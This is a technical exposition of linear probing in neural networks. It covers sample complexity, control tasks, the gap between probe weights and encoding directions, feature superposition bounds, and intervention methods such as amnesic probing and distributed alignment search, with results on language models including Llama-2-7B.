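The number of examples a probe needs depends on where the target lies among the directions of the activations. Let q be the variance of the activations along one principal direction, and c their covariance with the target there. Emneby and colleagues write the ridge weight on that direction as

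c / (q + λ/n)

Even if a direction has nothing to do with the target, c is rarely zero in a sample. For a target with variance 1, its typical size is √(q/n), so least squares (λ = 0) gives the direction a weight of about 1/√(qn). The activation along the direction has a typical size of √q, so the direction adds about 1/√n to the readout's output, whatever q is. Under least squares, then, each of what may be thousands of irrelevant directions adds about the same error to predictions.

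Ridge regression reduces that harm by the factor q/(q + λ/n), which is small for low-variance directions. Suppose the activations have variance 10 along 50 directions and 0.01 along the other 4,046, and that λ/n = 1. A target along the high-variance directions keeps 91% of its true weight. For large n, noise in the fitted weights adds about 42s²/n to the held-out error, compared with 4,096s²/n under least squares, so the probe needs roughly a hundredth as many examples to reduce this part of the error to the same level. A target along the low-variance directions would keep only 1% of its weight, so it would need a much weaker penalty and far more examples.

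Few directions seem to matter for predicting birth year. Emneby and colleagues used half of the prompts to find the principal directions and the other half to measure each direction's covariance with birth year. For 3,976 of the 4,096 directions, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 fell outside that range, where chance alone would put about 11.

### When an exact fit to noisy data does little harm

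A readout can fit noisy targets exactly and still predict new data well, which researchers call benign overfitting. This can happen when a few high-variance directions carry the target and a very large number of low-variance directions absorb the noise.

Suppose that there are k high-variance directions and d − k others, each with a small variance q. If d − k is much larger than n, the small components of any two activations are nearly perpendicular, so they add roughly (d − k)q times the identity matrix to XXᵀ. This has the same effect on the high-variance directions as a ridge penalty of λ = (d − k)q, even though nobody chose a penalty. The readout fits the remaining noise by spreading small weights over the other directions. As long as this built-in penalty is too weak to shrink the true weights much, the noise adds approximately

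s²(k/n + n/(d − k))

to the held-out error. For k = 20, n = 400 and d = 4,096, that is only 15% of s². With n close to d, the approximation fails and the peak returns. Belkin and colleagues note that Bartlett and colleagues proved more general bounds in 2020, also based on how the variance is distributed over the directions.

Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, study the same effect in maximum-margin classifiers. In their simulation, 100 coordinates each agreed with the true label 70% of the time, and the rest were random. They reversed 5% of the labels and fitted the classifier to 100 examples. The classifier always fitted every label, including the reversed ones. As they added random coordinates, up to 3,000 coordinates in all, the error on new examples first fell and then rose. Irrelevant coordinates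 let the classifier fit wrong labels without changing its relevant weights much, but with too many of them, their noise outweighs the signal.

Chatterji and Long also prove that benign overfitting is possible, with the error approaching the share of wrong labels. Their theorem requires d to be at least a constant times n² log n, among other conditions. Even if that constant were 1, the theorem would cover a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations only if it had at most about 34 training examples, so it does not cover most probes on language models.

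### Shuffled labels

Testing on new inputs is the most direct protection against a chance fit. Researchers often add a control in which they shuffle the labels used for fitting but leave the activations and test labels unchanged. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models sorted activations into three classes according to the state of the evidence available to the model. Their accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones, about the same as guessing among three classes.

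*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the shuffled-label control tests whether a held-out score depends on the link between activations and labels, and not just on the label frequencies or the fitting procedure. If the researcher repeats the whole search with shuffled labels, the control can also reveal a score inflated by trying many layers and reporting the best one. But it cannot detect near-duplicates shared between the fitting and test data. Shuffling breaks the match between the duplicates' labels, so a probe that had only memorized the duplicates would still beat the control.

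Shuffling every label separately can also make the control too easy to beat. If a label is more common at some positions in a sequence than at others, a probe can score well from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore includes a control that shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. The probes predicted whether activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success on a task. Their AUC exceeded the control's by 0.284 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their performance.

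*Refit the Probe* (2026) keeps the pattern of positions in another way, by swapping whole label sequences between inputs. On a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even, the real probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while the controls stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed by memorizing a label for each word. In a dataset of grammatical labels, the same words turn up in both the fitting data and the test data, so a probe that has learned that "dog" is a noun will be right about "dog" in new sentences. As Barez and colleagues recount, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. In the version for words, the researcher gives each distinct word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. The probe's selectivity is

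selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Unlike shuffled labels, these random labels carry over to the test data, so a probe can score well on new sentences by memorizing words. If an activation depended only on its word, a dataset with 100,000 tokens but 5,000 distinct words would contain only 5,000 distinct activations. By Cover's count, a linear readout in 4,096 dimensions could separate almost any yes-or-no labeling of those words. Activations in language models also depend on context, which makes memorizing harder, but the number of distinct words may still matter more than the number of tokens.

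Low selectivity does not show that a property is absent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for probes of the length and depth of the links between words in a sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties depend more on context than on the word itself, so a random label for each word was easier to decode than the true value. For other targets, the fitting and test data shared no word sequences, so the control could not predict the test labels and its R² was negative. Selectivity is the probe's R² minus the control's, so it was higher than the probe's own R².

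The control labels should also be as unevenly distributed as the real ones. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used a random letter from A to D as the control label for each of 191 multiple-choice questions about images. Selectivity was above 25 percentage points at one position in the models and below 10 at another. But 71 of the real answers were A, so always guessing A would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the control. A probe that had learned only the most common answer could therefore have a selectivity of 12 points. Selectivity at the first position is clearly higher than this, but at the second it is consistent with no information about individual answers.

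High selectivity shows that the probe is doing more than memorizing arbitrary labels. Barez and colleagues also take it as a sign that the activations encode the property itself, but the probe could be relying on something correlated with the property.

### How few dimensions are enough?

Another test is to measure how many dimensions a readout needs to separate the real labels. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) estimates how far random projections can compress activations before the two classes stop being separable. Each test used 256 logic problems, few enough that a readout with thousands of dimensions could separate almost any labeling. If the activations were nearly perpendicular to one another and the labels random, the readout would need about 128 dimensions. This follows from Cover's result that half of all labelings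 of n points in d dimensions are separable when n = 2d. If the real labels need far fewer dimensions, that is evidence of structure, whereas a perfect fit in the full space is not.

In their main model, the number of dimensions needed for an intermediate result dropped just before the model wrote that result, and rose again afterwards. Ordinary linear probes stayed accurate for much longer. The two measures can therefore lead to quite different conclusions about when a quantity is easy to read.

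### Untrained networks

A probe can also do well on new inputs because the input already contains the answer and the network's architecture happens to make it readable. Researchers test for this by fitting a probe to an untrained copy of the network. Random layers alone can help a probe, as they did in Alain and Bengio's digit experiment.

Random layers can do this because they compute many different nonlinear functions of the input. For example, the exclusive-or of two bits becomes linearly decodable after enough random ReLU units, because the activation vectors for the four possible inputs are then usually linearly independent. More generally, Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) prove in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that a single, wide enough random ReLU layer will very probably make two bounded sets of inputs linearly separable if there is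 a gap between them. The sets can be infinite, so a suitable readout would also classify every new input from them correctly.

In one version of the theorem, the required width grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Simpler data can require much less. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) considers two classes that lie in different r-dimensional subspaces, and a random layer that squares its outputs. The width needed to separate the classes grows roughly as r³ and does not depend on the dimension of the full input space. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the paper estimates a width on the order of 1,000, which is within the range of ordinary networks.

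If a probe decodes a quantity clearly better from a trained network than from its untrained copy, training has made the quantity easier to read with that probe and that number of examples. The belief-state networks in the previous section passed this test. The comparison is fair only if the researcher tunes the penalty separately for each network, because random weights can spread variance differently over the directions. If the probe does equally well on both networks, it provides no evidence that the network learned to compute the quantity, but the trained network may still use it.

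## Do a probe's weights show how the quantity is stored?

A probe's weights generally do not point in the direction activations move when the quantity changes. The weights have to respond to the quantity while cancelling whatever else varies in the activations, and this cancelling can make them point in a very different direction.

Two coordinates are enough to show this. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, consider a signal s and an unrelated disturbance d, such as a heartbeat in a brain recording. The first coordinate picks up both, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

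x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d

The readout with weights (1, −1) outputs s exactly. But raising s by 1 moves the activation by (1, 0), so the probe direction and the encoding direction are 45 degrees apart. The probe gives both coordinates weights of equal size, although the second does not depend on s.

A coordinate that is nearly useless on its own can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class, the coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output correlates at 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone and 0.04 for the second.

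A weight near zero also does not show that a coordinate lacks the signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that when two measurements are equally informative, the fitting procedure may give weight to one and almost none to the other.

### From the weights to the encoding direction

Haufe and colleagues give a correction that turns a readout's weights into an encoding direction. Subtract the averages from the activations, write ŷ = w·x for the readout's output, and split each activation into a part that follows the output and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with it:

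x = aŷ + e

Taking the covariance of both sides with ŷ gives Σw = a Var(ŷ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Since the variance of the output is wᵀΣw,

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Haufe and colleagues call the vector a the activation pattern. If s and d in the first example both have variance 1, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then Σw is (1, 0) and the output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

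The pseudoinverse does not make this correction. For the single row (1, −1), it is the column (½, −½), which still points along the weights. The two methods agree if there are as many independent readouts as dimensions.

The weights of a least-squares probe satisfy Σw = c, where c lists the covariances between the coordinates and the target, so the pattern points along c. For a yes-or-no label, this is exactly the direction of the difference between the class averages, which you can compute without fitting a probe. The pattern equals c/(R² Var(y)), while the average shift in the activations per unit of y is c/Var(y), so a probe with an R² of 0.5 gives a pattern twice as long as that shift.

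The pattern also doesn't depend on which weights are chosen among those that differ only in the null space. On the data used for fitting, Σw depends on w only through the readout's outputs, so all the readouts that fit the two activations in the earlier example, including (0, 1, 1) and (10, 11, −9), have the same pattern.

The weights and the pattern point in the same direction only if w is an eigenvector of Σ. This is true of every w when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in practice. A very strong ridge penalty also turns the weights towards c, but a penalty chosen for accuracy may not bring them close to it.

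Haufe and colleagues tested this on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. They fitted logistic classifiers to 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each. The average correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty on the weights' absolute values and 0.76 with a penalty on their squares. After the correction, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The plain covariance of each channel with the label did equally well. All three classifiers put large weights on a region that contained only a disturbance. They did this consistently across datasets, so those weights would have passed a significance test.

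Real brain recordings provide a partial check, because we can predict from physics how the signal from a small electrical source in the brain spreads over the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythmic signals from 59 electrodes on a resting person's head. A single source could reproduce each of the five patterns with a correlation of at least 0.96, but the best single-source fits to the weights had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

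### What the correction assumes

The formula gives a pattern for any linear readout, even an inaccurate one. The pattern is the encoding direction only if the activations depend linearly on the quantity, the readout recovers the quantity accurately, and everything else in the activations is uncorrelated with the readout's output.

A poor readout gives a misleading pattern. In the first example, the weights (1, −½) give the output s + ½d. The corrected pattern is then (1.2, 0.4), which wrongly suggests that s affects the second coordinate. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a readout's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

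A model may also store a quantity nonlinearly. If it arranges the days of the week on a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector describes both.

In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) object to using the corrected pattern to explain a readout's predictions. They fitted two linear readouts of age to brain scans from 2,600 people. One could use only a box around the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, and the other only one hemisphere. Both had errors within 6% of an unrestricted readout's. The two readouts' corrected patterns looked nearly the same and extended over areas that the readouts could not use.

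This follows from the formula, since two readouts with nearly the same outputs must have nearly the same pattern. The objection is sound, but it concerns a different question. The weights show which coordinates a readout uses, which is what someone needs to know to explain why a probe made a certain prediction. Understanding how a network stores age requires the pattern, because it shows how the activations vary with the readout's output.

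Mauri and colleagues also limit their causal interpretation to quantities that affect the data, as ageing affects the brain. If the activations instead produce the quantity, the pattern can include directions that correlate with the ones responsible but don't help produce it.

### The two directions in language models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measures how far apart the directions are for 150 logistic probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two language models. To label each activation, the researchers took it from the model's written reasoning, inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct.

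Three vectors were computed for each probe: the weights in the original coordinates, the corrected pattern, and the difference between the class averages. The table gives median cosines.

| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of class averages | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of refits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

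The first row follows almost entirely from algebra, because the two directions would coincide exactly under least squares. The main finding is in the second row, where the typical angle between the weights and the pattern is about 73 degrees in Llama and 77 degrees in Qwen, so most of each weight vector is perpendicular to the encoding direction.

The researchers trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The weights varied more across these refits than the patterns did, even though any two refits shared three quarters of their training questions. The likely cause is error in estimating the covariances, as happens in discriminant analysis with few examples.

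Because the labels in this experiment are effects of the activations, the difference of averages reliably describes how the two classes differ, but it may include differences that had no influence on the answer. Only an intervention can show whether adding the weights or the pattern to the activations changes the network's output.

### Storing more features than dimensions

An artificial network adds no measurement noise, so a probe only has to cancel other information about the input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng analyse this case in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). They define a feature as a number that depends on the input text, such as 1 if the text is about cats and 0 otherwise. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one.

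Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each of m features:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i, and aᵢ is its representation vector, which gives the encoding direction. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with x is within some tolerance ε of zᵢ. The output of the probe is

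bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

Garg and colleagues call the contributions of the other features interference. An accurate readout requires bᵢ·aᵢ to be close to 1 and the total interference to be small. A probe vector should therefore be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of other features, but the representation vectors need not be perpendicular to one another. In the two-coordinate example, the representation vectors of the signal, (1, 0), and the disturbance, (1, 1), are 45 degrees apart, but the probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover both without interference.

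If the representation vectors are linearly independent, the pseudoinverse gives probe vectors that remove all interference. This is impossible when there are more features (m) than dimensions (d). Removing all interference would require the m × m matrix of dot products bᵢ·aⱼ to be the identity, which has rank m, but the rank of this matrix is at most d.

A network may store more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active (not zero) at a time. Researchers call this superposition. For example, a plane can hold three yes-or-no features whose representation vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, with each vector also serving as the probe for its feature. When one feature is active, its probe outputs 1 and the others output −½. When two are active, their probes output ½ each and the third outputs −1. A threshold of ¼ therefore gives the right answer for every feature when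 at most two are active. When all three are active, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is.

If at most k of a network's m features are active at once, the number of dimensions it needs depends on the decoder. The table leaves out constant factors, which for linear decoding depend on the tolerance. The example in the table uses natural logarithms.

| Decoding | Dimensions | For m = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
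|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 115 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 1,380 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, a theory from around 2006 about recovering signals with few nonzero entries. Its decoder finds the list of feature values that would produce the activation and has the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose the first of the three features in the plane has value 1 and the other two are 0. The lists that would produce this activation are (1 + t, t, t) for any number t, and the decoder picks (1, 0, 0), which is correct. The pseudoinverse of the matrix of representation vectors instead gives the list with the smallest sum of squares, (⅔, −⅓, −⅓).

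### Why linear decoding needs more dimensions

Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough by choosing the representation vectors at random. Each entry is 1/√d or −1/√d, so each vector has length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of d random signs, and its absolute value exceeds μ with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). The m features form about m²/2 pairs, so once d is larger than about 4 log(m)/μ², there is a choice of vectors for which no pair's inner product exceeds μ in absolute value. The proof takes μ = ε/k and uses each feature's representation vector as its probe. If the feature values lie between −1 and 1, each of the k active features adds less than ε/k to the interference, so the total stays below ε.

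The proof that linear decoding is impossible with far fewer dimensions must allow the probe vectors to differ from the representation vectors. It has four steps.

1. Consider the matrix of all the numbers bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix of low rank with such a diagonal must have some large entry off the diagonal.
2. Apply the theorem to every group of about m/(4k) features. If d is too small, each group contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k.
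3. Draw a graph that connects every such pair. Since no group of that size is free of connections, Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, implies that there are many connections in total. At least one probe must then respond this strongly to 2k other features.
4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. An input that activates just those k features pushes the probe's output more than ε away from zero, although the probe's own feature is absent.

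The bound still holds if each probe also adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no features and any order-preserving function. If such a probe separates the inputs with the feature from those without it, a threshold on the weighted sum also separates them. They leave two-layer decoders as an open problem.

If the number of features active together, k, is fixed, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, which supports the idea that language models rely on superposition. The limit on k is much tighter. With 4,096 dimensions, a million features and a tolerance of ½, the random construction guarantees accurate readouts for at most four active features.

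That guarantee covers every possible combination of active features, including the one for which all the interference adds up. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks what happens for a given set of active features when the representation vectors point in random directions. Positive and negative interference then mostly cancel, so the total grows like √k instead of k. Without noise, the readouts of all m features are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

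d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2m/δ)

For 4,096 dimensions, a million features, a tolerance of ½ and a 99% probability, this allows 26 active features instead of four.

A probe's score is an average over inputs, so it depends more on the typical case than the worst one. But the directions in a trained network need not be random, and features do not occur together at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions. Their interference can help a readout when both are present, but can mislead it when a text mentions Christmas in July.

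All these results assume that features are represented linearly, but show that this does not guarantee an accurate linear readout. A network can store a feature along a fixed direction and also store so many other features in the same space that no linear probe reads it accurately.

### How far apart can the two directions be?

Garg and colleagues show that a feature's two vectors can be almost perpendicular even if its readout is accurate. Take nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ of length 1, one for each feature, and two further directions p and q, also of length 1, that are perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Then set

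aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p,  bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q

The inner product bᵢ·aⱼ equals cᵢ·cⱼ, so the probes work exactly as well as they would without p and q. But the cosine between a feature's probe vector and its representation vector is only 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9. The angles of 73 and 77 degrees in the language models are therefore not evidence that the probes are faulty or that the features are not linear.

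A probe that isn't aligned with the encoding direction must be longer to respond equally strongly to the feature. When bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is 1/(|aᵢ||bᵢ|), so a probe at a cosine of 0.25 to the encoding direction must be four times as long as one that points along it. Independent noise of equal size in every coordinate would then add sixteen times as much variance to its output. If neither vector may be longer than 1 and bᵢ·aᵢ must be within a small tolerance of 1, the two vectors must nearly coincide.

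The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder has encoder weights that read each feature and decoder weights that write it back, and the two often differ. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which weights give a feature's true direction. Their framework resolves this by giving each feature two directions, with the encoder corresponding to the probe vectors and the decoder to the representation vectors. Vompa adds that a standard encoder reads each feature with one weighted sum and a simple nonlinearity, so it may miss features that a network stores too densely for linear decoding.

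### Predicting activations from properties

An encoding direction computed for one property can include the effects of correlated ones. Suppose one property moves the activations along (1, 0) and another moves them along (0, 1), and both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The covariances of the two coordinates with the first property are (1, 0.8). The correction of Haufe and colleagues and a difference of averages cannot separate the two effects, but a regression that predicts the activations from both properties at once can, and gives (1, 0) for the first property.

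In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use what they call an encoding probe, a ridge regression that predicts a model's activations from several sets of properties. They then drop one set, refit, and see how much the share of unexplained variance rises on held-out data. The rise measures what that set contributes to the prediction beyond the others.

One study applied an encoding probe to wav2vec2, a speech model with 768-dimensional activations. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, comparing these scores does not show which property shapes the activations more. The encoding probe measures both contributions on the same scale, and by that measure speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity.

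The two kinds of probe gave the most different results in a version of the model that Shen and colleagues had trained further to recognize speakers. In its top layers, nearly all the variance became unexplained when they dropped speaker identity, while dropping the speech sounds made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers better than chance.

Shen and colleagues also asked whether probes for grammar succeed only because words tend to have fixed grammatical roles. In wav2vec2 and in the text model BERT, removing grammatical properties from the regression left more of the variance in activations unexplained, even though the regression still included a vector for each word. Removing the word vectors had a larger effect. This is evidence that the activations vary with grammar beyond what the word vectors capture, but those vectors represent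 words imperfectly, and the grammatical labels could supply some of the missing word information. Shen and colleagues caution that the size and richness of each set of properties affect its measured contribution, and that properties left out of the regression can distort the results.

A quantity can be easy to read out even if it contributes little to the variance. If the disturbance in the two-coordinate example has variance 100 and the signal has variance 1, the signal accounts for 1/201 of the total variance, or about 0.5%. It would look negligible in an encoding probe, but the readout (1, −1) still recovers it perfectly.

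## Does the network use what the probe reads?

A probe reads a network's activations without changing them, so it can't show whether later layers depend on them. To test that, researchers change an activation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Removing, swapping and steering

Let v be a direction of length 1 and x an activation. Removing the direction means subtracting the activation's component along it:

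x′ = x − (v·x)v

A swap, or interchange intervention, uses two inputs, a base and a source. The network runs on the base input, but its activation receives the component along v that it had for the source input:

x′ = x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base)v

Researchers can also swap the whole activation, and they call both kinds of swap activation patching. Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the direction v to the activation x, giving x′ = x + αv.

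As Barez and colleagues explain, removal tests whether behaviour depends on the information, while a swap tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Steering also tests sufficiency, but a large enough α can push the activation well beyond its usual values.

The result of a swap depends on whether it uses the probe direction or the encoding direction. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the probe (1, −1) reads the signal s exactly, and the encoding direction is (1, 0). Suppose s is higher by 1 in the source than in the base, and the disturbance d is higher by 3. A swap along the probe direction adds (½, −½). This changes a later unit that computes x₁ − x₂ by 1, the full difference in s, but changes a unit that reads only x₁ by ½. A swap along the encoding direction adds (4, 0), because the difference in x₁ includes the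 change of 3 in d as well as the change of 1 in s.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the representations of the language model BERT to test whether it relies on them to predict words. If it does, its predictions should get worse.

Removing one probe direction often leaves information about the property in the activation. In the example, the removal turns the activation into (d + ½s, d + ½s). The original probe then outputs zero, but both coordinates still covary with s. Elazar and colleagues therefore fitted a linear probe, removed its directions, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this until no probe did clearly better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

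It can remove too much. In the example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves nothing, so the disturbance disappears along with the signal. Elazar and colleagues used two controls for such damage. In one, they removed the same number of random directions. In the other, they gave the model back the correct labels, retrained the word-prediction step, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

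They applied the method to BERT's final activations. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
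| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the final prediction step.

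The effect of removing a property also depends on the task. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, BERT predicted it with 57.7% accuracy. Removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% after removing the same number of random directions. For phrase ends, the figures were 56.2% and 57.3%. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions left only 12% accuracy, so removing the property itself could lower it little further.

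More precise erasure methods should reduce this problem. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE would leave (d, d), which contains no linear information about s but keeps the disturbance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the experiments with such methods for this reason.

Random directions are a weak control if the activations barely extend along them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They took models that handle both text and images and removed the direction between the average text and image representations while the models answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a navigation task and raised it by 5.6 points on a logic task. In a separate test over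 eight layers, removing it hurt accuracy on the spatial task 15.2 points more than on the logic task. The average difference was −1.9 points for random directions that removed as much of the activation, so the amount removed does not alone explain the damage.

### Learning a direction from interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction by its effect on the output instead of how well it predicts a label. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. For a single direction, it works as follows:

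1. Choose a base and a source input, and work out what the output should be if the quantity of interest took its value from the source.
2. Swap the activation's component along the current direction v.
3. Compare the network's output with the expected one.
4. Adjust v by gradient descent to reduce the difference, without changing the network's own weights.

DAS finds several directions by learning a rotation of the activation space and swapping some of the rotated coordinates. The researcher has to choose how many to swap, but a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too.

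*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) compares DAS with ordinary probes on a small transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks. Each task required two remainders from division but not a third. Linear probes and DAS found only the two relevant remainders, but a nonlinear probe also reliably decoded the irrelevant one. This is a reason to prefer a weaker probe when studying what a network uses.

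### Why a good probe can be useless for steering

Linear probes can also mislead. Emneby and colleagues compared least squares, ridge regression and DAS as ways to find a direction. They argue that least squares tends to put large weights on directions along which the activations barely vary, whether or not the network uses them.

The argument uses the principal directions of the activations, along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. Subtract the averages from the activations and the targets, and let zⱼ be the coordinate of activation j along one principal direction and fⱼ its target. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the ridge objective splits into a separate problem for each direction, which is to minimize

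Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives wΣzⱼ² + λw = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by n and solving for w gives the same weight that determined how many examples a probe needs,

w = c / (q + λ/n)

with c again the coordinate's covariance with the target and q its variance.

Suppose a target with variance 1 is unrelated to a direction along which the activations have variance q. In a sample of n examples, the two will still have a covariance of about √(q/n) by chance. Least squares divides this covariance by q, which gives the direction a weight of about 1/√(qn), and this grows without limit as q shrinks. Ridge regression with penalty λ divides by q + λ/n instead, so the weight is at most about √(qn)/λ, which shrinks with q.

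An invented example with 8,000 inputs shows the size of the effect. One direction has variance 10, correlates with the target at 0.6, and affects the network's output. The other has variance 0.0001, covaries with the target only by chance, and does not affect the output.

| | Direction the network uses | Unused direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1.9 | 0.00011 |
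| Least-squares weight | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| Ridge weight, λ = 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.00009 |

The least-squares probe points mostly along the unused direction. This barely affects its predictions, because the activations vary so little there that the large weight typically changes the output by only 0.011, compared with 0.6 for the useful direction. However, a swap using this probe would transfer only about 3% of the difference between the source and base activations along the direction the network uses. A swap using the ridge probe would transfer nearly all of it.

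### Results for belief states and birth years

Emneby and colleagues first tested this on the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on the Mess3 process and whose beliefs a linear readout could decode. They fitted new readouts to all sequences of up to eight tokens, weighting each sequence by its probability. To steer the network towards a chosen belief, they used the pseudoinverse to find the smallest change in the activation that would shift the readout by the required amount. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those implied by the chosen belief.

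The second test used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit the model predicted gave the decade. At layer 8, on the last token of the name, Emneby and colleagues swapped the activations' components along one direction between pairs of people. They then averaged the ten possible decades, weighted by the model's probabilities for the digits, and compared the result with the decade of the person whose component had been swapped in.

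In the table, probe loss is the mean squared error of a linear readout, and intervention loss is the mean squared error of the model's output after the intervention. The ridge penalty is the one that gives the lowest intervention loss.

| Network and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
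| Mess3, ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe had the lowest probe loss, but intervening with it did almost nothing. In Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The square root of this loss gives the typical distance between the model's prediction and the source's decade, which was 3.7 decades after a least-squares swap and 2.7 after a ridge swap. After a DAS swap it was still 2.5 decades, so even the best direction gave only partial control over the prediction.

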